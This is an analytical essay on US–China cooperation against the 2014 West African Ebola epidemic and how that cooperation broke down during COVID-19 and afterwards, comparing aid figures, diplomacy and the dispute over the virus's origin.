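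Two days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which the United States had proposed. The Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. According to The Global Observatory, it had never before called a health problem such a threat. It called on governments to lift travel bans that isolated the three countries, and to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. But the resolution obliged nobody to send anything. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014) noted that, apparently because of Russian concerns, the Council acted under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers recommendations, rather than Chapter VII, which allows compulsory measures.

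The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any before it, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). Her Chinese counterpart, Wang Min, supported a leading role for the UN and listed what China was sending. Smith believes that seeing the two governments agree helped keep politics out of the response. That may be true, but Beijing gave up nothing by voting for the resolution, and with so many co-sponsors it is hard to say how much its vote mattered.

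After the vote, Smith and Ryan Hass, the council's China director, visited the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai. For most of the meeting, each side recited what it was already doing. Then Smith showed Cui a US CDC graph projecting a steep rise in infections and said that only their two countries were big enough to slow it. Cui said he would speak to his government.

China's mobile laboratory reached Sierra Leone on 25 September. On 24 October Xi announced a fourth round of aid, much larger than the first three combined, which included a 100-bed treatment unit for Liberia. Chinese builders started building it two days later in the car park of a stadium outside Monrovia, the Liberian capital. A Chinese medical team of 163, mostly from the army, arrived in mid-November, and the unit opened on 25 November.

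The American troops had begun building treatment units around Liberia in October but did not staff them. Michigan Public (2014) reported in early November that the WHO was still looking for aid groups to run 14 of the planned units. By then, many Liberian Ebola hospitals that had turned people away in September had empty beds. The Chinese unit discharged its first three cured patients in January 2015, and most of the American soldiers had gone home by March. On 9 May, the WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola, although a few cases appeared there later.

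### Money, people and beds

The United States contributed far more than China by nearly every measure. Huang (2017) compares the two countries' spending and laboratories in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*. Lightsey (2016), who served as an officer with the American force, gives troop numbers in *Fighting Ebola*.

| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in 2014, UN database | $1,763 million | $47 million | Huang |
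| Money, China's own total | – | 750 million yuan ($123 million) | Huang |
| People | 2,692 soldiers at the peak; 1,000 US CDC staff over time | Nearly 1,200 medical staff over time | Lightsey, Aboaf, Wang |
| New treatment beds in Liberia | 525 | 100 | Aboaf |
| Laboratories | 12 | 2 | Huang |
| Local people trained | Over 24,000 | About 12,000 | Aboaf, Huang |

The totals reported for Chinese aid differ because they cover different things. The official figure of 750 million yuan covers the first four rounds of aid, including goods and staff. Aboaf's $125 million is almost certainly the same sum at a slightly different exchange rate, although she describes it as money pledged to the WHO and other organisations. Medical Xpress (2014) and others reported a pledge of $81 million, then worth about 490 million yuan. This is probably the fourth round alone, since the first three came to 231 million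 yuan, leaving about 520 million for the fourth. The UN's figure of $47 million leaves out Chinese doctors and much of the equipment. Some of the gap may also be money that China had promised but not yet spent, since Aboaf found that it had paid out very little of its pledge by the end of 2014. A fifth round, which China announced in November 2015, was mainly for reconstruction.

Even on China's own figures, the United States gave about fourteen times as much. Huang argues that China looks more generous if each country's aid is divided by its income per person, which puts China close to Britain and ahead of the other rich donors. But this calculation overstates the generosity of any country with a large population, because a government pays for aid out of its total revenue. China had the world's second-largest economy.

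Huang's count of American beds, 1,700 in 15 units, is also too high. It is close to the Pentagon's September plan for 17 units of 100 beds each, but the army built fewer and smaller units as cases fell. The American commander, Major General Gary Volesky, told Michigan Public that he did not want to leave the Liberians with anything they couldn't sustain. In the end there were ten units of 50 beds, according to Aboaf, and one of 25 beds for health workers.

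### Joint work and separate work

In November 2014 Cui visited Smith and Hass and showed them a photograph of American soldiers unloading a Chinese plane in Liberia. He told them, "We are bending the curve together," and said he had framed a copy for his office. Smith remembers the cargo as mobile laboratories, but Aboaf and Huang both describe it as supplies, and China's mobile laboratory had landed in Sierra Leone. The US Air Force did help, with the large forklifts the Chinese needed to unload their planes.

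Americans and Chinese also worked side by side at a Chinese laboratory in Sierra Leone, which Rice (2020), in *Six Crises*, recalls as an example of their cooperation in the "hot zone". The two countries shared training too, though less directly. Besides the 24 epidemiologists from the programme in China, there was a company of Liberian army engineers, trained by Chinese soldiers, who then helped the Americans build a treatment centre.

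The closest scientific cooperation came after the worst of the epidemic. Liu's laboratory joined the US CDC, the WHO and Sierra Leone's health ministry in a study of how long the virus persists in survivors, who can carry it in their semen for months and infect their sexual partners. The four institutions tested samples to a common plan and published the results together.

The United States and China worked separately on treatment and construction, which took most of the money and people. Smith says the two militaries had "no practical coordination" on the ground, although both sent people to the same planning meetings. Aboaf found that each country built its own centres on its own timetable, and thinks this probably led them to duplicate each other's work. The Chinese unit in Liberia is a likely example, since it opened when beds there were already empty and infections in Sierra Leone were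 still rising. If the two governments had planned together, they might have put those hundred beds in Sierra Leone.

The United States and China cooperated least over a drug, where money and prestige were at stake. ZMapp was an experimental treatment from the American company Mapp Biopharmaceutical. It was slow to make because it was grown in tobacco plants, and supplies ran out in 2014. A small Beijing company, Mabworks, and a Chinese military academy used information in the ZMapp patent to make a similar drug, MIL-77, in mammalian cells. They soon had about 100 doses, some of which went to a British army nurse and an Italian nurse, who both recovered. Mabworks said it had a licence, but some American officials suspected it had infringed patents, including two owned by the American and Canadian governments. The epidemic had not stopped the Americans from caring who owned the drug, but later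 in 2015 the companies reached a commercial settlement that let Mapp sell MIL-77 everywhere except China.

### How much the response achieved

The treatment units that the United States and China built in Liberia came too late to treat many people with Ebola. In *The Chinese Ebola Diagnostic and Treatment Center in Liberia as a model center*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2015) report on their own team's work at the Chinese unit from November 2014 to March 2015. The team saw 125 outpatients and emergency cases and treated 77 of them at the unit. It confirmed only 10 cases of Ebola, six of whom recovered. None of the team caught the disease.

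The American units were no busier than the Chinese one. Stars and Stripes, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that 11 US-built units treated 28 Ebola patients and that nine of them received no patients. US Public Health Service officers staffed a 25-bed clinic for health workers, which treated 42 people, 18 of them with Ebola, according to Medical Xpress (2015). If this clinic is one of the 11, as Aboaf's count suggests, the other 10 units together treated 10 Ebola patients, the same number as the Chinese unit.

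New infections in Liberia fell from about 367 a week when the American troops arrived to fewer than two when they left. Lightsey, who was proud of the operation, concedes that nobody has shown what caused the drop, though he thinks the soldiers' arrival gave people confidence. The decline had begun before the new treatment units opened. KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons* quotes a New York Times report that many officials thought quick, inexpensive measures by Liberians had done much more than the building programme.

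The decision to build still looks reasonable given what people knew in September, because too few beds would have done much more harm than empty ones. The US CDC had warned that in the worst case 1.4 million people could be infected by January, and patients were dying outside the gates of full hospitals.

Chinese staff treated far more people in Sierra Leone. According to *Prognostic Analysis of Patients with Ebola Virus Disease*, the Chinese team at Jui hospital, near the capital Freetown, admitted 661 patients between October 2014 and mid-January 2015, and 269 of them had Ebola. The National Interest's *White-Coat Warriors* (2015) reports 295 confirmed cases at the Chinese unit in Liberia. That figure is inconsistent with the team's own report and probably refers to cases at Jui.

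The Chinese mobile laboratory at the hospital reportedly did about a fifth of the country's Ebola tests. Wang says it could handle more than 100 samples a day by the end of October, compared with 70 for the American laboratory, while Aboaf gives its rate as 40 to 60 tests a day. The laboratory was valuable at either rate, because without quick tests, people with malaria or another fever had to wait beside people with Ebola.

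### Why they went, and what it cost them

Chinese officials were open about their self-interest. "China by helping West African nations is also helping itself," said the health minister, Li Bin, and others spoke of building a barrier against the virus. But the risk to China was fairly low, because it had no direct flights to the three countries. The government was more worried about a single case spoiling one of the international events it was hosting that year. In August it barred athletes from the affected countries from some events at the Youth Olympics in Nanjing. Sierra Leone and Liberia refused to send teams, and Nigeria withdrew after the Chinese isolated its athletes. A month later China voted for a resolution expressing regret over the isolation of the affected countries.

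China's interests in Africa probably explain more of the aid. As many as 20,000 Chinese lived in the affected countries in the summer of 2014, and Chinese firms were doing about $15 billion of work in West Africa. China accounted for 47 per cent of Sierra Leone's trade. A scholar at a Chinese government think tank wrote that health aid was the most effective part of China's public diplomacy in Africa. Aboaf adds that Xi wanted a better relationship with Washington and that joint work on Ebola would help make Obama's visit a success.

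Obama also faced pressure at home. Critics had accused him of reacting slowly, and in autumn 2014 a Liberian visitor died of Ebola in Dallas and two of his nurses caught it. The White House had already called the epidemic a top national security priority. In February 2015 it claimed that the United States had "built, coordinated, and led an international response". A Chinese state newspaper pointed out that American soldiers were not staffing the units they built. Both governments plainly wanted the credit, though Smith insists that neither president was trying to outdo the other.

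American persuasion may have led China to give more aid. Before September China had promised only about 31 million of the eventual 750 million yuan. The other 96 per cent came after Rice's trip to Beijing, and most of it after Smith's meeting with Cui. But this was also when the epidemic was growing fastest, the UN was asking for almost $1 billion, and Obama was complaining in public that China lagged behind. China might well have increased its aid without the private requests. It also preferred to work through the UN. Aboaf suggests that it may not have trusted the United States enough to start a joint project, or may have feared that others would accuse the two countries of running the world together.

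Neither government made a strategic concession. Both spent money and put their people at some risk, but treating patients in Monrovia gave neither an advantage in a possible war over Taiwan, and Chinese success there did not come at the expense of the United States. The two countries mostly acted in parallel, but they coordinated in the laboratories, in the Security Council and on the runway.

The cooperation survived other disputes. At their joint press conference in November 2014, Xi spoke about Ebola, and Obama denied that the United States had stirred up the protests then blocking streets in Hong Kong. In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of millions of federal employees. That month the two governments held a symposium on Ebola and signed a memorandum on new infectious diseases. Neither tried to make its help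 in Africa conditional on anything else.

Several conditions made this easy. Neither the United States nor China controlled or claimed the region, and the three governments there wanted help from both. The epidemic had not started in either country, so neither had to answer accusations of causing it. SARS, by contrast, began in China, and Chinese officials had tried to hide it. The Ebola aid also gave neither country much of an advantage over the other, so there was very little rivalry for fear of the disease to overcome.

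### Africa CDC and its headquarters

The health ties outlasted the epidemic for a time. China finished a permanent laboratory near Freetown in January 2015, and in June 2016 Sierra Leone made it a national reference laboratory for diseases like Ebola. *The Practice of the Public Health Cooperation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85 Chinese specialists had served there by 2020. In September 2015 the American aid agency USAID and China's commerce ministry agreed to coordinate their aid to Africa and to meet every year.

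Ebola had also convinced many African governments that the continent needed its own disease agency. The African Union signed a memorandum with the United States in April 2015 and one with China in June 2016, according to Aboaf, and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) opened in Addis Ababa in January 2017. (Smith dates both memoranda to 2016, but Aboaf cites the US CDC's 2015 announcement.) Both countries' CDCs lent experts to Africa CDC and helped with its training programmes. Smith says that it later played a vital part in Africa's response to COVID-19.

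By 2018 the two governments were drifting apart. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that year, both sent help, but Aboaf found no evidence that they worked together, though they had promised in 2015 to coordinate. They offered competing vaccines, and the WHO used the one from the American company Merck, which had gone through more testing than the Chinese one.

China offered to pay for and build a permanent headquarters for Africa CDC. In early 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde had reported that computers in the African Union's main building, another gift from China, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. Both China and the African Union denied it. In early 2020 American officials objected to the new headquarters, saying China wanted the building so it could obtain Africans' genetic data. China denied this too. Chinese builders started work that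 December, and China handed over the finished headquarters in January 2023.

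## The breakdown of cooperation over COVID-19, 2017–2020

COVID-19 was a harder test than Ebola of whether a common danger can override rivalry, because it killed people in both countries. By the end of 2020, the official death toll was about 1.8 million worldwide, including some 350,000 in the United States. Yet the two governments cooperated less than they had against Ebola in West Africa. They had let many of the health ties they built after SARS weaken before the pandemic began.

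### Fewer Americans in Beijing

The US CDC had cut its staff in China by more than two-thirds since Donald Trump took office, according to *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, a March 2020 Reuters report published by The Business Standard. The cut became an election issue, and counts of it varied. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, checked a claim by Joe Biden against CDC figures. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is U.S.-China Cooperation on COVID-19 Still Possible?*, a set of short essays from late March 2020, described a steeper fall.

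| Source | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 8 Americans and 39 Chinese, March 2019 | 3 Americans and 11 Chinese, December 2019 |
| The Business Standard | 8 Americans and about 40 Chinese, January 2017 | 3 Americans and about 10 Chinese, March 2020 |
| ChinaFile | 10 to 12 Americans and 40 Chinese, undated | 1 or 2 Americans and "a handful" of Chinese, March 2020 |
| Biden, on television | 44 people | 4 people |

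The first two counts are almost certainly the same figures, since both come from the CDC and differ only on when the office still had 47 people. If both dates are right, the office kept its full size for two years and then lost 33 people within nine months. The CDC's web page may also have been out of date in March 2019, because people who had watched the cuts told Reuters that the cuts took about two years. The ChinaFile contributor was counting staff from all American health agencies, and the last figure may be so low because Washington evacuated most of its health staff when the epidemic began. Biden's starting total included Chinese employees, while his final total seems to have included only Americans.

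The programme for detecting new diseases lost all four of its American staff and five of its ten Chinese staff. Linda Quick, the only American from the US CDC working inside the Chinese CDC, advised its training programme for field epidemiologists. She left China in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*, another Reuters report. The National Science Foundation closed all its foreign offices in 2018, including the one in Beijing, and the aid agency USAID closed its Beijing office in 2019. The US Department of Agriculture moved the manager of an animal disease programme out of China.

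Some of this was about money. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to help other countries spot new diseases, and the money ran out in 2019. In January 2018, the agency had told its staff that it would narrow the work to ten countries, which did not include China. It said it ended Quick's post because of China's "excellent technical capability". George Conway, who held the post from 2012 to 2015, recalled that American officials had long argued over whether China should pay for its own training.

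Rivalry mattered too. An American official told Reuters that the White House had pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China because it thought the relationship was one-sided. When the ambassador, Terry Branstad, defended the American presence, an administration official told him to "get with the program". USAID said it had lost access to Chinese officials and that China's development model did not fit American values.

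China was also becoming a more difficult partner. It had shared the H7N9 flu virus in 2013, but in 2018 it failed to give American laboratories samples despite repeated requests. That April it ordered researchers to pass data through government centres before foreign colleagues could use them. In *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, Seligsohn traces the mistrust to Obama's last years, when American officials began to worry about why China wanted biological samples from Africa. She writes that under Trump, Washington took little interest in its health staff in Beijing, and that people the staff had worked with kept their distance because the wider relationship was souring. The main agreement on scientific cooperation lapsed for 18 months, and the two governments renewed it only shortly before the outbreak.

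US–China health cooperation had survived more than a decade of disputes before 2017, but much of it ended during the trade war, although neither government formally linked the two.

Bao-Ping Zhu, who held Quick's post from 2007 to 2011, thought that governments "could have moved much faster" if someone had been in it. Scott McNabb, a CDC epidemiologist for 20 years, blamed Chinese secrecy and doubted that an adviser would have changed much. The Chinese agency had sequenced the virus by 3 January, so Quick might have told her superiors that it was new six days before China announced it. But the agency's director was already in touch with his American counterpart, and for most of January the Chinese agency's staff did not know how far the virus had spread. She might have been most useful later, in helping the Americans understand what China was learning.

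### What China held back in January

On 30 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia, both of which leaked within minutes. The WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak the next day from ProMED, an American mailing list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. Under international rules revised after SARS, China should have notified the WHO within 24 hours of judging that the outbreak might be an international emergency. On 3 January Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak.

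Chinese scientists identified the virus quickly, but their government stopped them from saying so. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reconstructs events from interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome by 2 January, and two more state laboratories had by 5 January. The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four laboratories check the result.

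A team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen also finished sequencing the virus on 5 January. On 11 January it put the sequence on an open website, and the state laboratories then hurried to release theirs. The next day the authorities in Shanghai closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The earlier order had delayed other countries by more than a week. Scientists in Thailand, for example, found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

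The silence about how the disease spread probably did more harm. For almost two weeks from 5 January, while Wuhan and its province held their annual political meetings, the Chinese CDC registered no new cases, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), also by the AP, describes a closed teleconference on 14 January, the day after Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS and that they must prepare for a pandemic. The next day, a senior official of the Chinese CDC said on television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. Xi Jinping did not speak publicly about the virus until 20 January, and the AP estimates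 that more than 3,000 people caught it between the teleconference and his statement.

The WHO publicly praised China's openness while complaining in private. "They're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV," its representative in Beijing told colleagues, referring to Chinese state television. The AP concluded that the WHO had flattered China in the hope of getting more information, rather than colluding with it as Trump claimed.

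American and Chinese officials have given very different accounts of the outbreak. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Timeline of the CCPs Coronavirus Cover up* (2020) states that on 1 January police detained Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned his old classmates about the disease. The Congressional Research Service gives a more careful account, in which police made him sign a reprimand on 3 January. He died of the disease five weeks later. The Chinese government's white paper *Fighting Covid-19* (State Council Information Office, 2020) describes the government's actions in the weeks before 20 January as a "swift response". Herlevi (2020), in *Fighting the Battle for the Pandemic Narrative*, interprets the white paper as an attempt by the Communist Party to control how people remember its conduct.

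The Chinese defence has some merit. An article in China Daily (2020) points out that China was informing the WHO and other countries, including the United States, from 3 January, and Gao did speak to Redfield that day. Even the Congressional Research Service accepts that China shared more information, and sooner, than it had over SARS. Ray Yip, who founded the US CDC's office in China, thought the wait until 20 January "not an unreasonable delay", because officials had already begun to act behind the scenes. In *US China Relations in the Age of COVID19* (2020), a collection from the Institute for China-America Studies, a think tank, Sourabh Gupta questions how well American perceptions of the early Chinese response matched the facts. After 20 January the United States still had almost two months to prepare, which it largely wasted.

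But the orders not to publish, the punishment of doctors and the missing cases are well documented. Much of the concealment was aimed at people within China rather than at Washington. Local officials avoided sending bad news to Beijing, and Beijing then kept what it knew from its own public.

### Offers of help

American officials offered on 4, 6 and 27 January to send CDC experts, but China did not accept. Haenle and Tcheyan suggest that Chinese leaders may have feared looking unable to cope or losing control of information, or may have distrusted the United States. Seligsohn blames the Americans too. She thinks they either underestimated Chinese laboratories or made a clumsy attempt to obtain the virus, since China did not need help mapping the genome and published it within days.

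In these weeks Trump was friendlier to Beijing than many of his officials were. On 24 January he publicly thanked Xi for China's efforts and "transparency". On 31 January he barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of overreacting. The two presidents discussed the epidemic by phone on 7 February (China Focus 2020), and afterwards Trump praised Xi on Twitter as strong and sharp. The same day the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, promised up to $100 million to fight the virus, on top of nearly 18 tons of donated medical supplies.

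The next day, Pompeo warned American state governors that China threatened their freedoms. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had already said that the epidemic would help bring jobs back to North America. These remarks gave Chinese officials reason to doubt that the offers of help were only about health.

American experts finally got into China through a WHO mission from 16 to 24 February, as they had during SARS. Clifford Lane of the US National Institutes of Health and Weigong Zhou of the US CDC took part. The mission was coordinated action, and it gave the United States a first-hand view of how China was bringing the epidemic under control. Seligsohn found little sign that the US CDC used what they learned. China had sent about 9,000 epidemiologists to Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to trace contacts, and she notes that Washington organised nothing similar for New York.

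The two governments also argued over samples of the virus. In late April and early May, American officials complained that China had still not shared any, which was probably true. Samples from China might have helped explain how the outbreak began. They were less important for making tests and vaccines, because laboratories could work from the published genome and the US CDC had grown the virus from an American patient's sample by early February.

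### From blame to withdrawal

In March the epidemic in China subsided while cases in the United States soared, and the quarrel shifted to who was responsible. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the disease to Wuhan. Four days later Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus", although the WHO had chosen the name COVID-19 in February partly because it did not refer to a place. Stanford FSI's *Virality Project (China)* treats Zhao's and Trump's remarks as part of a contest between officials to deflect blame for the pandemic's harm. On 25 March the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus".

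The expulsion of journalists grew out of a separate dispute. In February the State Department classed five Chinese state media organisations as foreign missions. The next day China expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters over a headline that called the country the "sick man of Asia". Washington then cut the number of Chinese citizens the state media could employ in the United States from 160 to 100. On 17 March China responded by expelling at least 13 Americans who worked for the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The expulsions removed some of the most experienced foreign reporters from China just when independent information about the epidemic was most valuable.

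Trump and Xi spoke again on 26 March. Trump announced that they were "working closely together", and the Chinese state news agency reported that Trump had promised to work personally to keep the relationship on track. One contributor to the ChinaFile collection wrote that the two governments could now take steps such as pooling vaccine research and coordinating the production of masks and ventilators. He thought this unlikely because many of Trump's officials regarded any outreach to Beijing as harmful, and Chinese officials were spreading theories that the virus originated outside China.

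The truce lasted a few weeks. On 14 April Trump suspended American payments to the WHO. By early May he and Pompeo were claiming to have evidence that the virus had come from a laboratory. They did not produce it, and most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China says it backs WHO in tracing COVID-19, denounces U.S. 'lies'*. China's foreign ministry answered 24 American claims in a rebuttal that Xinhua's *Reality Check of US Allegations Against China on COVID-19* (2020) reproduced. On 24 May the foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned that relations were nearing a "new Cold War", as DW's *Beijing* (2020) reported. The argument over the virus's origin continued after Trump's first term ended.

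The quarrel also reached the UN Security Council. On 23 March António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the virus. China wanted a resolution that supported the WHO, but the United States would not accept any mention of the agency. France and Tunisia suggested referring to "specialized health agencies" instead, but the United States blocked that version on 8 May. On 1 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2532, which called for a pause in fighting of at least 90 days and did not name the WHO. The resolution came five months after the WHO declared an emergency, compared with less than six weeks for the Council's Ebola resolution. The delay was not over the ceasefire, which both governments said they supported.

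On 29 May Trump said he was ending the US relationship with the WHO, but formal notice did not reach the UN secretary-general until 6 July. When the United States joined, Congress had set the condition that it could leave only after a year's notice, so the withdrawal had not taken effect when Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. China had meanwhile promised $2 billion over two years to help other countries with the pandemic. Trump's decision gave Beijing a chance to appear the more responsible power at little cost.

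### What scientists and traders kept doing

Scientists cooperated much better than their governments did. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days of seeing Zhang's sequence, and the first volunteer received it in Seattle on 16 March. Chinese doctors published the first detailed descriptions of patients in British and American journals, which gave hospitals elsewhere some warning. The Chinese CDC published others in its own weekly bulletin, which it had modelled on an American one and started only weeks before the outbreak with help from the US CDC's staff in Beijing. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers made up a larger share of the world's coronavirus research in the first months of the pandemic than before it.

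Most of this needed no permission from Washington, and scientists gained credit for publishing first. They depended more on Beijing's permission, as the closure of Zhang's laboratory showed. In April two Chinese universities posted, then removed, notices that research on the virus's origin needed official approval. American politics interfered too. That month the National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that had studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years.

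The United States and China kept trading medical supplies because each country needed them. Before the pandemic, China made about half of the world's face masks. When the epidemic began, China kept nearly all of its masks for its own hospitals and bought about two billion more abroad in five weeks. This was legal and understandable, but it left other countries short when the virus reached them. The United States had made its own position worse in 2018 and 2019 by putting tariffs on Chinese masks, gloves, goggles and thermometers. It lifted some of these tariffs in March 2020.

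From late March the US government chartered aircraft to collect supplies from Shanghai and other Asian cities. In early April it told 3M to send respirators from its overseas factories to the United States, and the company agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mainly from China. Beijing allowed the shipments but tightened its export checks after foreign buyers complained about faulty masks and test kits, which delayed some deliveries. The trade shows that the two economies still depended on each other. It is weaker evidence of cooperation between the governments, because China was selling goods it now had in surplus to a country that urgently needed them.

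The dependence also gave each side a new reason to compete. American politicians of both parties concluded that the United States must stop relying on China for medical goods, and Chinese officials publicised the masks and doctors they sent to Italy and elsewhere.

The two countries shared even less on vaccines. The Chinese company CanSino and a military research academy began their first human trial in Wuhan on the same day as Moderna's in Seattle. In May Xi promised that any Chinese vaccine would become a "global public good", and the US government launched a vaccine programme of its own that included no Chinese products. The same month American agencies accused hackers linked to China of trying to steal vaccine research, which China denied. In July the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, accusing it of being a base for spying, and China closed the American one in Chengdu.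 In September the United States refused to join COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, partly because of the WHO's role in it. China joined in October.

A vaccine that ended the pandemic would have helped both countries, whichever one developed it. But the first country to develop one could also reopen its economy sooner and win gratitude abroad. Neither government was willing to give up the chance to be first by pooling its research with the other.

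### Why the danger did not bring them together

The most popular explanation in the United States, at least among Trump's critics, is Trump, and the timing supports it to some extent. He praised Xi while the virus was mainly in China and attacked China when Americans began to die in large numbers and voters might hold him responsible. When Reuters reported that Quick's job had ended, Trump's campaign accused Democrats of "siding with the Chinese". But his opponents were tempted to blame China too. In April Biden's campaign released an advertisement claiming that Trump had "rolled over for the Chinese" and had trusted Xi too much. And Xi's officials spread the story about the US Army even though he didn't face an election.

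Chinese secrecy explains the failure to cooperate in the first weeks better than anything the Americans did. It came before the insults, and local officials had also hidden cases from Beijing during the 2003 SARS epidemic, when relations with Washington were much warmer. But secrecy does not explain why the two governments failed to cooperate after late January, when China had published the genome and was reporting cases daily. By then the United States could have made more use of the WHO mission, and the two sides could have agreed on how to share scarce supplies.

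In February 2020, Haenle and Tcheyan suspected that the United States and China might still work together on an epidemic that began elsewhere, but not on one that began in either country. Their cooperation over Ebola fits this view. Their cooperation over the swine flu of 2009 and the Chinese bird flu of 2013 fits less well, but swine flu turned out to be mild and few people caught the bird flu, so there was much less to blame anyone for. An epidemic's place of origin probably harms cooperation most when the epidemic is also very deadly, which is when cooperation would be most valuable.

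Cooperation was harder because the epidemic hit the two countries at different times. In January and February 2020, when China was in crisis, many Americans thought the virus was a Chinese problem. By the time New York's hospitals were full, China had nearly stopped its own epidemic and could present that as proof that its system of government was better. The virus threatened both countries that year, but for much of it one government was frightened while the other was complacent or proud.

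The decline since 2017 affected nearly everything else. Officials who have worked together for years can call each other even when their leaders are quarrelling, but by 2020 few such officials remained. Seligsohn reports that the remaining Americans in Beijing had no regular contact with the Chinese CDC, whose staff were politically cautious and working around the clock. The two governments had also stopped holding the regular meetings where they might have agreed on access for experts before an emergency. More contact would have given each side a better chance of understanding the other's intentions, though it would not have made Wuhan's officials honest.

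### What another American president could have changed

If someone else had become president in January 2017, US–China health ties would probably have been stronger when the virus appeared. Another administration could have asked Congress to renew the Ebola money and kept Quick in her post at trivial cost. It might still have cut some staff, since China had become rich enough to pay for its own training. It would also have faced the same Chinese restrictions on data and samples.

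A different president taking office in January 2020 would have inherited the reduced staff in Beijing, and the Chinese authorities would still have silenced doctors, delayed releasing the genome and kept quiet from 14 to 20 January. American experts might have entered China a little sooner if the president had asked through the WHO from the start. From March, a different president could have prevented much of the public rupture. Trump's administration used the name "Chinese virus", blocked the Security Council's compromise and gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO, and most of his recent predecessors would probably have avoided these steps.

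He or she would have been much less likely to obtain a strategic concession. No American president could easily have sent scarce masks to China in April 2020, or promised Beijing a share of the first vaccines while Americans were dying. Xi would have found it equally hard to give foreign investigators free access to Wuhan's hospitals and laboratories, because they might have found evidence against his own officials.

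## Disease cooperation since 2021

SARS had led the American and Chinese health agencies into a decade of partnership. COVID-19 was far deadlier, killing more than a million Americans and, by the WHO's estimate, causing about 15 million deaths worldwide, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021 alone. Yet the two governments built almost nothing together in response. They argued about where the virus had come from, kept one old science agreement alive in a narrower form, and took opposite sides on a new pandemic treaty before the United States left the WHO. If greater fear of a common danger made governments cooperate more, these two should have come out of the pandemic with stronger joint defences than they had before it.

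### The search for the origin

Both governments had a practical reason to find the source of the virus. The best protection is tighter control of the wildlife trade if the virus spread from animals at a market, or safer laboratories if it escaped from one.

In January 2021 scientists chosen by the WHO began a four-week visit to Wuhan, including two weeks in quarantine, and then wrote a report with Chinese colleagues. They judged it "likely to very likely" that the virus had reached people from bats through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had escaped from a laboratory. But China had shown the visiting scientists only summaries of the records of 174 early patients. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the laboratory theory needed more study, and the United States and 13 other governments complained of delays and missing data. In July the WHO proposed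 a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to conduct a 90-day review of the virus's origin. In August 2021, four of them leaned towards an animal origin with low confidence, which in intelligence reports means that the evidence is thin. The FBI leaned towards a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the rest were undecided. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. The Energy Department had moved to the laboratory theory by early 2023 and the CIA followed in January 2025, both with low confidence.

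In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. Later that month China published a white paper suggesting the virus might have appeared in the United States first. In June a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety of its laboratories.

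The question is still open mainly because China has refused to share these records. China would not have lost any military or commercial advantage by sharing them, but its leaders could reasonably expect Americans to use whatever they found against China. In March 2025, a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic.

The two governments had another chance to cooperate in December 2022, when China suddenly dropped its strict controls and the virus spread through most of its population within weeks. American officials said they were ready to supply vaccines more effective than China's own, but Beijing did not accept. China reported very few deaths until mid-January, when it announced nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals. The United States began requiring negative tests from passengers arriving from China, and Beijing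 complained that such rules were political.

### A smaller science agreement

The two governments did save their general agreement on science and technology, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The agreement provides no funding, but it gives government agencies on both sides a legal basis for joint projects. One such project in the 1990s followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China and showed that folic acid prevents spina bifida, a serious birth defect.

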